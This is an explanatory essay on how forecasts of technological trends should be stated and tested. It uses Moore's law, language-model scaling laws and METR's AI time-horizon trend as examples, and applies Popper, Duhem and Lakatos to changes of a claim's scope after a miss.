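# Changing the scope of a scaling claim, and what counts as a fair test of a trend

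## What a claim about a trend has to say

Many technology forecasts take a rate of change that has been steady for several years and extend it into the future. A trend claim is a statement that a named quantity will keep changing at a stated rate, over a stated range, until a stated date. The most famous is Moore's law, which concerns the number of components on a computer chip. Research on artificial intelligence has added two more that people argue over: scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources used to train it, and the growth of the time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. Much of the argument is about what was originally claimed.

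Suppose Ana and Ben follow a laboratory that trains five language models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before. Each model's error is 11% lower than its predecessor's, as the laboratory's curve predicted. The first four models come out a year apart, but the fifth takes three years because funding is delayed. Ana says the trend held, since the fifth point lies on the curve. Ben says it broke, since he expected error to fall 11% a year and the last 11% drop took three years. They agree on all the numbers, but Ana is measuring progress against computing power while Ben is measuring it against time, and the laboratory never wrote down which one it meant.

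To avoid this dispute, whoever makes the claim has to specify the quantity, how to measure it, and which tasks or devices the claim covers. They must also say whether time, money or computing power drives the trend, and give the curve's form and rate. They need to set an end date or another limit beyond which the claim no longer applies, and state how far a point may fall from the curve before it counts as a miss.

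### Components per chip

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, supplied most of these. Gordon Moore then ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, and the quantity he tracked is easy to misremember. Adding components to a chip at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. Past some point more of the chips come out faulty, and the cost per component climbs again. Moore's quantity was the number of components at the bottom of that cost curve. He put it at 50 in 1965 and judged that it was doubling roughly every year:

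N(t) = N₀ × 2^t, with t in years after 1965.

Ten doublings multiply the starting number by 1,024, so starting from 50 components gives 51,200 in 1975. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reads the starting value off Moore's graph as 64, which gives 65,536, close to Moore's published figure of 65,000. Moore had little evidence for the trend. Brooks counts only four real data points, because the fifth, for 1959, represents a single component before anyone had made an integrated circuit.

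Moore also expected much less from circuits that need large capacitors and inductors, which store energy in a volume and so cannot shrink in the same way. He was confident about the rate over the short term and "a bit more uncertain" about the longer term, though he saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years. He did not say how much error to allow, which matters because his article supports two different figures for 1970. From his cost curves he expected about 1,000 components per chip, while a yearly doubling from 64 gives about 2,000. A true count of 1,000 would have matched the first figure but been half the second.

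Brooks concludes that Moore's ten-year forecast held up. Later versions of the law changed both what doubles and how fast. The phrase "at least ten years" still makes the forecast hard to assess, because Moore committed to the trend up to 1975 and left open what would happen after that.

### Error against computing power

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's error to the computing power, data or parameters used to train it, parameters being the adjustable numbers inside the model. In terms of computing power, the usual form is

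L = a × C^(−b) + E.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and C is the computing power spent on training. The constant a sets the overall scale, and b sets how fast the loss falls as C grows. E is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much computing power is used, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the law without a floor and found b to be about 0.05, which makes the curve very flat. Halving the loss means halving C^(−0.05), so C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, got the same ratio by reading the axes of a published graph, where lowering the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the computing power.

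The compute needed to halve the loss depends heavily on the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.050 for training with an ideal batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates) and 0.057 for their actual runs. At 0.057, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times as much compute, less than a fifth of the increase needed at 0.050. Kaplan and colleagues said to use 0.050 for prediction, so a reader who uses 0.057 will get a different forecast from theirs.

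A floor changes the picture again. Hoffmann and colleagues put one into their formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study behind what people call the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. Suppose that the loss stands at 3 and the floor at 1.7. Only 1.3 of the loss is then open to improvement, and no budget will bring the total down to 1.5. Someone who says that "error halves for every so many doublings of computing power" has to say whether they mean all of the error or the part above the floor.

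The 2020 claim was specific about its range. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all Transformers, on text from the web. They offered the extension to images, audio and video as a conjecture for others to test, and they left open whether lower loss would bring better performance at useful language tasks. They also estimated where their law for computing power had to fail. If training makes the best use of computing power, C, and never repeats text, the amount of text grows only as about C^0.26. By their separate law for data, the loss can then fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). The law for computing power has the loss falling faster, as C^(−0.05), so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. They put this point at around 10,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a million billion operations a second, kept up for a day) and a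 loss of about 1.7, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They stated the limit as an amount of computing power and gave no date for reaching it.

### Task length against the calendar

The third example does have dates. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published it in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks from software engineering and neighbouring fields, then ran 13 AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, which turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

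p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time people needed for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so the "50% horizon" is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The model can still complete some longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those values imply a β close to 1 in natural logarithms, at which the model should still finish about one in nine eight-hour tasks.

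The trend comes from plotting each model's horizon against its release date:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d),

where t is now calendar time and d is the doubling time, the time a quantity growing exponentially takes to double. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, for the years 2019 to 2025, and rounded the best horizon to 50 minutes in their summary. Sixty months hold 60/7, or about 8.6, doublings. Two to the power of 8.6 is about 380, and 380 times 50 minutes is roughly 317 hours. They counted a working month as 167 hours, so the extrapolation arrives at nearly two working months by early 2030. It passes the one-month mark after about four and a half years, in the second half of 2029.

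This result depends heavily on the doubling time and hardly at all on the starting value. Starting from 59 minutes instead of 50 brings every later milestone forward by less than two months. Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time. With everything else unchanged, a doubling time of 249 days gives about 134 hours after five years, which is less than one working month, while 171 days gives nearly 1,370 hours, about ten times as much and more than eight working months.

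Against the list of parts, the claim looks like this.

| Part | The March 2025 extrapolation | Firm or conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time | Firm |
| Tasks covered | 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software and machine learning | Firm for the measurements; conditional for real software work |
| Driver | Calendar time, by release date | Firm, with growth in computing power in the background |
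| Form | Exponential | Conditional on the trend continuing |
| Rate | Doubling every 212 days | Firm for 2019–2025, conditional afterwards |
| End | A horizon of one working month, between late 2028 and early 2031 | Conditional on form and rate |
| Error allowed | An 80% interval, about two years wide | Covers uncertainty about the past trend only |

The original paper states the conditions. Kwa and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and wrote that the interval left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the results carry over to real tasks and whether the growth rate would change. The most recent models already hinted at faster growth. Kwa and colleagues named three things that could change the rate. Training models to act over many steps might speed up growth, or might prove a one-off gain. Limits on computing power would probably slow growth somewhat. AI systems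 that do AI research would speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours.

This statement is careful but hard to score. If the one-month horizon arrives in 2033, the interval will have missed, but a defender can correctly answer that it was calculated assuming an unchanged growth rate. A version meant to be scored would have used a wider interval to account for doubts about the growth rate.

### From computing power to dates

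Ana and Ben's quarrel comes down to one substitution. The scaling law gives error as a function of computing power and contains no clock. To get a date out of it, somebody has to add a second claim, about how fast computing power will grow. If it doubles every g months, and the floor is left aside, the loss after t months is

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(−b × t/g),

and it halves every g/b months. Kwa and colleagues cite a doubling time of six to ten months for the computing power used in training. With b at 0.05, the loss would then halve every 10 to 17 years. Those years come from the spending pattern as much as from the law. Freeze the computing power per model and the loss stops falling, while the law in compute stays exactly as true as before.

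The second claim, a forecast of computing power, needs one assumption about budgets and another about the price of hardware, because computing power is money multiplied by operations per dollar. The hardware assumption brings a trend like Moore's law into a forecast about AI without anyone mentioning it.

The time horizon has the reverse problem. It is already a trend in time, so it needs no conversion, but it leaves out the inputs that produced it. Kwa and colleagues note that the computing power behind the most impressive language models rose at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 (2019) and their own study, and they were unsure whether it could rise by many more factors of ten in the following five years. If that growth slowed and horizon growth slowed with it, the trend in time would fail, but a relation between horizon and computing power, if anyone had stated one, might still hold.

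### Inside the data and beyond them

A curve can fit every existing point closely and still predict the next one poorly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, showed this with the Chinchilla formula. When they fitted the formula to all of the runs, it described them well, including the largest. They then fitted it only to the smaller runs and used it to predict the loss of larger ones, the largest of which used 50 times the computing power of the largest run in the fit. These predictions were less accurate, and their accuracy fell further as the gap in computing power widened. Li and Maddison were promoting a rival formula, so they had a reason to look for this weakness, but they tested for it on the data the Chinchilla team had used to derive its law.

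Suppose one made-up curve is 3 × C^(−0.05), which has no floor, and another is 1 + 2 × C^(−0.083), which has a floor of 1. As C goes from 1 to 1,000, the curves stay within about 1% of each other, and ordinary noise would hide the difference. At C = 1,000,000,000, the first gives 1.06 and the second 1.36. Soon after that, the first drops below 1, which the second can never do. A forecaster with data only from C = 1 to 1,000 could not have told which curve the data followed.

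A floor is hard to estimate from few runs. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) fits a floor, scale and exponent to six training runs, and describes this as the limit of what six points can determine. It also finds that a 2 to 4% gap in loss can correspond to a large gap in computing power. Under a power law with no floor and an exponent b of 0.05, a 4% miss in loss corresponds to a 2.2-fold miss in computing power. A claim about a trend therefore has to say whether its allowance for error is measured in loss or in computing power, or the two sides will disagree about whether a miss is trivial or enormous.

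Theory might eventually settle which curve to trust, but it does not yet. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about developing such a theory. They still describe scaling laws as empirical regularities that hold within a family of model designs, and report that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. A forecaster who extends a curve past the range of the data is therefore relying on how well it has held so far.

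Nobody could check the end of the METR trend's five-year extrapolation on the tasks that produced it. The extrapolation ends at a horizon of 317 hours, but the longest tasks in the 2025 collection took people about 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that measuring a horizon of a given length requires many tasks of about that length. Checking the end of the forecast would require writing longer tasks, which would change what the claim covers.

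## How changing a claim's range can shield it from evidence

The scope of a trend claim is the range of tasks, hardware, resources and dates it covers. A scope change widens, narrows or replaces that range after someone has made the claim. Adding longer tasks to METR's collection would be a fairly harmless scope change, but others let a person keep saying that a trend holds, or that it is failing, whatever anyone measures.

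Five kinds of range change commonly shield a claim from evidence. People usually blame proponents, who expect a trend to continue, for these changes, but sceptics, who doubt that it will, can make all of them too.

| Change | A proponent's version | A sceptic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Widening after success | Time horizons grow on schedule in software, so she claims the same growth for all office work | Models fail at one kind of puzzle, so he concludes that they cannot reason |
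| Narrowing after failure | Growth stalls on software tasks, so she now claims it only for tasks that a program can score | Models pass the mathematics exam he expected them to fail, so he now doubts only that they can do research mathematics |
| Replacing the measured quantity | Chips stop getting faster, so she points to the energy each calculation uses | Test scores rise as forecast, so he asks about profits |
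| Replacing the driver | Error stops falling with training compute, so she turns to test-time compute, the computing power a trained model uses while it works on a problem | Error keeps falling with computing power, so he asks whether it is falling per dollar |
| Moving to new hardware | One kind of chip reaches its limit, so she counts its successor | The successor stays on the curve, so he says the law was only ever about the old chips |

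The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law to other hardware by tracing the growth of computing back through vacuum tubes and relays. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi objected that people kept changing what the law was about. When AI companies began to talk about new scaling laws, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained about a change in what drives the trend.

Widening a claim, unlike the other changes of range, makes it easier to refute. If a proponent says that horizons double every seven months in all office work, slow progress in accountancy would prove her wrong, though it would not have counted against her claim about software. But all her measurements still come from software. And if progress in accountancy is slow, she can retreat and say that the software trend has held all along. She would then have gained attention from the wider claim without risking more than her claim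 about software.

Changing the quantity being measured produces a different claim. The energy used per calculation might keep falling for years after chips stop getting faster, which would be worth knowing but would not make her right about speed.

### Claims that no result can refute

Suppose Ben says that AI systems will not manage software tasks that take a person a day. When they do, he points out that a program could check the answers, and asks for projects with vague instructions. When they manage those too, he asks about legal work, and then about running a laboratory. Each request is reasonable on its own, and would be a fair test if Ana had claimed that the trend holds in every kind of work. But Ben's own claim has become "there is some domain where the trend will fail", and Ana could keep showing him successes in new domains without ever refuting it.

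Proponents of a scaling trend can also shield a claim from evidence by leaving its measure and domain unspecified. Anyone can check the claim "this measure will stay on trend in this domain until 2028" in January 2029 by looking up one number. To refute "some measure in some domain will stay on trend", a critic would have to show that every measure in every domain had left its trend. Nobody can list them all, so however many fail, a proponent can always suggest another.

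In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), the philosopher Karl Popper calls the possible observations that a theory rules out its potential falsifiers. A theory is falsifiable if it has at least one. The claim about one measure until 2028 has many, since any reading outside the allowed band would falsify it, while the claim about some measure somewhere has none. Dropping the end date can have the same effect, because someone who says that a stalled trend will resume, without saying when, can always wait another year. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) similarly distinguish the power law for a model's error, which a flattening curve would refute, from the claim that unpredictable new abilities will appear as models grow.

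### What a pass is worth when someone picks the measure afterwards

A closed list of measures is only slightly better than an open one. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on five measures of AI progress. Each measure has a 0.8 chance of staying on trend until 2028 if Ana is right about the trend, and a 0.4 chance if Ben is right. Assume for now that the measures are independent, so knowing one result doesn't help predict the next.

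Suppose Ana names one measure in advance and it passes. The probability of a pass was 0.8 if Ana is right and 0.4 if Ben is right, so the result was 0.8/0.4 = 2 times as probable if she is right. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and an onlooker should multiply their earlier odds by it. Someone who began at even odds should now give Ana's view odds of two to one, or a probability of about 67%.

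Now suppose Ana says only that at least one of the five will pass. She is wrong only if all five miss, so her chance of being right is

P(at least one pass) = 1 − (1 − p)^5.

The chance of at least one pass is 0.99968 if p is 0.8 and 0.92224 if p is 0.4. The likelihood ratio is about 1.08, which raises the onlooker's confidence that p is 0.8 from 50% to 52%. Ben also expected at least one pass, so seeing one is hardly evidence against his view.

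Her claim can still fail, and failure would be very strong evidence against it, because five misses are 243 times as probable on Ben's view as on hers. But even if Ben is right, all five measures will miss less than 8% of the time. With ten measures to choose from, all ten would miss only 0.6% of the time.

The damage is worse when the audience does not know that Ana chose the measure after seeing the results. Suppose one measure passes and four miss. Each miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one third, so the five results together have a ratio of 2 × (1/3)^4, or about one to forty, which is strong evidence for Ben. An audience that hears only about the pass, and assumes that Ana named the measure beforehand, will take it as two to one in her favour.

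Ben's evidence is also weaker if he picks a measure after seeing the results. A miss on a measure he named in advance would be three times as probable on his view as on Ana's. But the probability that at least one of the five will miss is 0.99 on his view and 0.67 on hers, a ratio of only 1.47. If both may pick after seeing the results, both can claim to have won whenever there is at least one pass and one miss, which happens 67% of the time if Ana is right and 91% of the time if Ben is.

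Real measures of AI progress are unlikely to be independent, because they test the same models. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that all five measures share a single result in some fraction of cases and are independent in the rest. That fraction is also the correlation between any two measures. The likelihood ratios in Ana's favour are then as follows.

| Correlation between measures | The measure Ana named passes | At least one of five passes | All five pass |
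|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.08 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.36 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Choosing a measure late does less harm when the measures are correlated, because their results differ less. If they always agree, whichever one Ana chooses has the same result as the one she would have named in advance. But then passing on all five is no stronger evidence than passing on one, so a proponent who defends a late choice by saying that the measures all move together cannot also count them as five successes.

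The two sides may disagree about the correlation itself. Suppose Ana believes all five measures reflect one underlying ability, so they pass or miss together, while Ben believes they reflect unrelated skills. The probability of at least one pass is then 0.8 on her view and 0.92 on his, so that result counts slightly against her view. One pass with four misses would refute her view outright, because it rules out mixed results.

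### Popper on saving a theory

Philosophers of science argued over such rescues long before language models existed. Popper was answering the conventionalists, who held that laws of nature are human inventions, closer to definitions than to discoveries. In their view, no measurement can refute the laws of mechanics, because people use those laws to decide which clocks and measuring rods are accurate.

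Popper listed four ways a conventionalist can protect a theory from a bad result. They can add an assumption invented for the occasion, change what the theory's terms mean, or question either the experimenter's reliability or the theorist's understanding of the theory. All four turn up in arguments about trends. A defender can say, perhaps correctly, that a funding delay explains the gap, that "computing power" should include what a model uses after training, that the test contained faulty questions, or that the critic has misread what the trend implied.

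Popper conceded that logic alone cannot rule such moves out. Nobody can tell from a theory's form whether it is open to refutation, because that depends on what its supporters do when evidence contradicts it. So he proposed rules for the supporters. They may add an assumption only if it makes the theory more testable, meaning that the amended theory rules out more than the old one did. If they change a definition, they must treat the result as a new theory and test it as one, and they may not quietly change how they use a word.

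In the earlier example, the laboratory's fifth model arrived three years after the fourth. Suppose someone defends the claim that error falls 11% a year by blaming the delay on funding. On its own, this excuse is an ad hoc change, meaning one made just to save a claim from a bad result, with no new prediction that could fail. They could instead replace the original claim with the prediction that error will fall 11% in any year in which the laboratory can pay for ten times the computing power. That change is not ad hoc, because a single well-funded year without improvement would prove the new claim wrong.

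Popper counted a theory as refuted only when researchers had found a reproducible effect that contradicted it, and he thought it harmless to attribute an unrepeatable measurement to error. By that standard, one model that arrives later than a trend over time predicts should not refute the trend, but several in a row might.

### Which assumption failed

Popper's rules are easiest to apply when everyone knows which claim a bad result counts against. About thirty years earlier, the physicist Pierre Duhem had argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that nobody in physics knows this. Physicists always derive a prediction from a whole group of assumptions, including theories about the instruments. If the prediction fails, they learn that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one.

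One of his examples is close to a dispute about measures. F. E. Neumann held that in polarised light the vibration runs parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that two beams crossing near a glass plate should then produce light and dark bands. He ran the experiment, saw no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness recorded by the photographic plate depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration, the energy of its motion. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim is consistent with the result if brightness depends instead on the average potential energy, the energy stored in the deformed medium.

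Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from how the whole body behaves, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

A METR-style forecast can fail for several reasons. Suppose the newest model's time horizon is half the forecast value. Growth in ability may have slowed. The timings for skilled people may be off, or the new tasks may be harder than the old ones for reasons unrelated to length. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and sets its number of attempts in a test, may have suited earlier models better. A defender who blames the harness is not necessarily evading the evidence, because the forecast did depend on it.

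The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in the 1950s. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people make drastic enough adjustments to their other beliefs. Duhem's and Quine's claims are commonly called the Duhem-Quine thesis, although the philosopher Donald Gillies explains them separately before suggesting a version that combines them.

The importance of this point depends on whether it is read weakly or strongly, a distinction the philosopher Imre Lakatos drew in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Alan Musgrave. The weak reading is that no experiment can single out one narrow assumption as false, and that many repairs are always possible. Lakatos thought this was trivially true. He rejected the strong reading, which adds that there is no rational way to choose among the repairs.

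His example is a thread that should break under any weight above one pound. Someone hangs two pounds on it and it holds. Perhaps a hidden magnet in the ceiling is pulling the weight up, or damp makes thread stronger and this one was damp. The scales may have been wrong, or the assistants may have misreported what they saw. Or perhaps this was not an ordinary thread but a "superthread", which never breaks.

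All of these restore consistency, but they differ in whether anyone can test them. Anyone who suspects damp can wet one thread, dry another and load both. Calling the thread a "superthread" narrows the law's scope after it has failed, to exclude the awkward case. Unless somebody can recognise a superthread before hanging a weight on it, the narrowed law can't be used to predict how the next thread will behave. Similarly, if a proponent says that the tasks on which a model did badly were not "real" software tasks, her critics should ask how she would have identified those tasks before the model attempted them.

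### Lakatos on when a revision is progress

To choose among repairs, Lakatos judges a theory together with its earlier versions. Each new version must keep whatever its predecessor got right. If it also predicts some new fact that seemed unlikely or impossible given what was known before, the series is theoretically progressive. If some of those predictions come true, it is also empirically progressive. A series that is not both is degenerating.

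Lakatos thought that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of ideas they have decided not to give up and a protective belt of other assumptions they adjust when tests go badly. For example, a Newtonian who finds a planet off course keeps the law of gravity, proposes an unseen planet, and works out where to look for it. Lakatos considered this rational as long as the adjustments kept leading to discoveries.

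His reason was that strict rules would have stopped good science. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, because he thought every atom was built out of hydrogen. Many measured weights were far from whole, such as chlorine's, which is about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and worked to improve purification methods, with some success, but the exceptions remained. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the idea to be without foundation. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some of the measured weights were averages over different atoms, but the theory he built on this failed.

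Ernest Rutherford's school found the answer in the 1910s. Two kinds of atom can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Chemists had assumed that a substance was pure if they could not separate it further. Once physicists stopped relying on that test, they could recognize natural chlorine as a mixture of roughly three atoms of weight 35 to every one of weight 37, which averages 35.5.

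When an exception to a law about pure elements was found, the law's defenders said the exception was not pure, which looks like the superthread case. Lakatos replies that the new definition of purity increased what the theory predicted. It implied that physical methods could separate what chemical methods could not. Nineteenth-century chemists had no reason to expect this, and physicists later did it. In his view, nobody ever had a rational reason to abandon Prout's programme.

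The example defends revision better than it shows when to stop. Lakatos admits to tidying the history. The real Prout denied that there were any exceptions and put chlorine at exactly 36. Prout's idea is also famous because it succeeded, whereas Crookes made the same kind of move with his averages and failed. Lakatos set no time limit on revision, and Prout's programme took about a century. He criticised Popper for wanting scientists to agree in advance on what would refute a theory, and held that people can identify the decisive experiments only in hindsight.

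That is acceptable for a research programme, because nobody had promised whole-number weights by a given year. But a trend claim has an end date, and people may have spent money because of it. Popper's demand is better for such claims, and it does not force anyone to stop the research. If horizons fall short of the forecast for 2028, the forecast has failed, but the idea behind it may still deserve another decade of work. Much of the heated disagreement in these disputes comes from failing to separate whether the forecast failed from whether the idea is worth pursuing.

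Lakatos also noticed a weakness that his rule shares with Popper's. Someone can keep patching a theory with unrelated changes that each make a new prediction, and some of those predictions can come true. Lakatos called this a third sense of ad hoc, alongside changes that predict nothing new and changes whose new predictions all fail. For example, a proponent who moves from chip speed to energy use to the number of chips sold, and correctly forecasts a rise each time, may only be finding things that are going up.

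### Conditions for a legitimate scope change

These arguments and the arithmetic of the five measures suggest four conditions. The first is that whoever changes the claim must record that the old one failed. This follows from Popper's rule that a changed definition makes a new theory. It also keeps the forecaster's record accurate. A forecaster who has revised a claim after each of three misses has three misses and one untested claim, but an audience that hears only the latest version may think it has held for a decade.

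The change also needs a reason that would hold even if the result had been good. In Lakatos's account, Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, circling a fixed sun. He changed the model because his third law required the planet to pull on the sun as well, and later because a planet cannot be a point of infinite density. No observation had forced either revision. Trend forecasters seldom have a theory this firm, but they can show that they stated the reason before the miss, or that it explains something besides the miss. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, ask for something similar in machine learning research, where they find too many narrow hypotheses that each explain one odd result. They recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their plans and predictions before running an experiment.

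The revised claim must also make a new prediction that could fail, and the other side should think it fairly likely to fail. Lakatos gives the example of someone who has seen one white swan and predicts another, and who learns little when it turns up. If both sides expect a prediction to come true, its likelihood ratio is near 1, so its success barely favors either side. The prediction should also depend on the change to the claim. Otherwise a proponent could add an unrelated forecast about chip prices to her revised claim and count its success as support, a loophole Lakatos discusses as the "tacking paradox".

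Finally, the same rules for changing a claim's range have to apply to both sides. If Ana may drop a measure as flawed whenever it misses, but Ben may not drop one as flawed when it passes, her record will improve whether or not the trend holds. The three philosophers say little about this because they were writing about theories and nature, not about two people keeping score.

Narrowing a claim can meet these conditions. Popper would not let a physicist save Newton's theory by saying that "all bodies are Newtonian except for seventeen anomalous ones", but Lakatos would allow it if physicists kept treating the seventeen as problems to solve and the new version explained some exceptions that the old one could not. On similar terms, a trend claim can be narrowed to exclude tasks without automatic scoring, provided its author says plainly that it no longer covers most office work.

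Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, argues that whether a move is ad hoc depends partly on its context. These conditions are largely about context, so they can be hard to apply to a sentence like "we should have counted test-time compute".

### A hard case

Ana forecasts that the 50% time horizon on a fixed set of software tasks will double every seven months for the next three years, starting from 30 minutes for today's best model. She allows an error of a factor of 1.5 either way and gives every model the same test-time compute budget. Her forecast for month 21 is 4 hours, so anything under 2 hours 40 minutes is a miss. The newest model's horizon at that point is 2 hours 15 minutes, so the forecast has missed.

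Ana then gives that model ten times the budget, and its horizon rises to 4 hours 15 minutes. She says newer models are built to use longer thinking and the old budget held them back, so the trend is intact. Ben says she went looking for a setting that would produce the number she wanted.

Ben is right that the forecast failed. Ana chose the budget, and the result fell outside her band, so the record should show a miss. Her reason is better than he allows, though. She did not invent it afterwards, because she had noted in her original forecast that a larger budget might suit later models. Since she knew of the problem when she fixed the budget, her reason can justify a new claim but does not excuse the miss.

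The starting score for that claim must also come from the larger budget. Comparing 30 minutes on the old budget with 4 hours 15 minutes on the new one gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, almost exactly the forecast, but the two scores were measured differently. When Ana reruns the first model with ten times the budget, it reaches 45 minutes. On the larger budget, the score therefore rose from 45 minutes to 4 hours 15 minutes, doubling every 8.4 months. Her seven-month rate would have given 6 hours, with a lower limit of 4, so the new claim barely fits, and she had seen the newest model's score before she made it.

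The two do disagree about what comes next. If horizons on the larger budget double every seven months from 45 minutes, they will reach 24 hours after another 14 months, or at least 16 hours allowing for error. Ben thinks the extra budget gave a one-off increase and that growth will continue at the old budget's pace of one doubling every 9.7 months. Horizons would then grow from the newest model's 4 hours 15 minutes to about 11.5 hours over the same 14 months. A result near either figure would be strong evidence against the other prediction.

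The hardest part is that Ana refused a similar change a year earlier. An early model had beaten the trend, and Ben asked her to rescore it on a tenth of the budget because few customers would pay for the full amount. She said the budget was fixed, so she cannot now multiply it by ten and still hold him to that answer. She could reopen his request and publish every model's horizon on all three budgets, with a separate forecast for each. If she will not, a horizon of 24 hours would still support her new claim, but Ben would have good reason to ask how many other budgets she had tried.

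## Moore's law as the hardware and the measure changed

The name "Moore's law" came into use in the 1970s, about a decade after Moore's first forecast. Engineers, journalists and economists have since applied it to at least nine claims, which differ in what doubles and how fast. People have often cited the track record of one version to support another.

Small differences in the doubling rate matter a great deal over decades. Ilkka Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that forty years of doubling every year gives about 100 million times as many transistors as forty years of doubling every three years. (Transistors are the tiny switches that make up most of a modern chip's components.)

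| Version | What doubles | Doubling time claimed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 12 months, until 1975 | Within a factor of two in 1975, if the most complex chip can stand in for the cheapest |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chip | 12 months until about 1980, then 24 | Growth slowed at once, then averaged about 25 months up to 2013 |
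| Popular version, from the 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months | Too high by a factor of 35 for Intel's processors by 2000 |
| Speed | Performance of a single processor | 18 months | Nearly true on one measure until about 2003, false on another; failed on both since |
| Price | Computing power for a fixed price | 18 months | 16 to 45 months in the late 1990s, depending on the price index |
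| Density | Transistors per unit of area | 18 months | 33 months from 1973 to 2013 |
| Package | Transistors in one package, which may hold several chips | About 24 months | About 25 months for Nvidia's largest processors, 2016 to 2024 |
| Graphics processors | AI calculations per second on one processor | About 12 months | Held from 2012 to 2022, mostly through simpler arithmetic |
| Kurzweil | Calculations per second for $1,000 | About 12 months in 2000, and shortening | About 30 months for graphics processors, 2006 to 2021 |

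### From the cheapest chip to the most complex

Moore's 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component. When he checked it in 1975, he plotted the most complex chips on the market instead. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, explained that costs rose so steeply beyond the cheapest point that the most complex chip could not be much more complex than the cheapest. That may have been fair in 1965, but it did not stay true. Tuomi reports that in Moore's 1979 chart, most of Intel's recent chips had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the limit.

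The last point on the 1975 chart was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. Moore counted two components per bit, or about 32,000 in total, which was half of what he had forecast. Brooks says the forecast held up and Tuomi says it was wrong, and both positions are possible because Moore never stated how large an error he would allow. The number of components had doubled nine times in ten years, starting from 64, instead of ten times, which is a good result for a forecast of a thousandfold increase. Tuomi's more damaging point is that Moore did part of his 1975 analysis as though the chip had 64,000 components, and that Intel withdrew the chip after a few months, so it was probably never the cheapest kind to make.

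In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) also revised the rate. He split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines let about 32 times as many components fit into the same area. Together these account for a factor of 640 in the 64,000-fold growth. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to clever design, such as better ways of isolating components from one another. But the new memory chip had almost no unused space left on it, so designers could not repeat that gain. Growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines alone, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years.

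Moore put the slowdown around 1980 because he knew that Intel was preparing memory chips of the same kind with 64,000 and 256,000 bits. Then engineers found that stray particles from the packaging erased stored bits. The new chips never went on sale as memory, and growth slowed immediately. Moore said in 1995 that he should have trusted his calculation over his inside knowledge. A factor of 640 in 16 years is a doubling about every 21 months, and he found that the later data fit that rate better than his two-year figure.

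This restatement comes closest to meeting the conditions for a legitimate scope change. Moore gave a reason before growth slowed, made a new prediction that could fail, and later published its errors. The unannounced switch from measuring the cheapest chip to measuring the most complex one is harder to defend, because a buyer who cares about cost would want to know about the cheapest.

### Where the 18 months came from

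Moore told an interviewer in 2000 that he had never said the doubling time was 18 months. By his account, a colleague at Intel got that figure by combining the doubling of components every two years with rising clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Tuomi doubts this explanation because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly.

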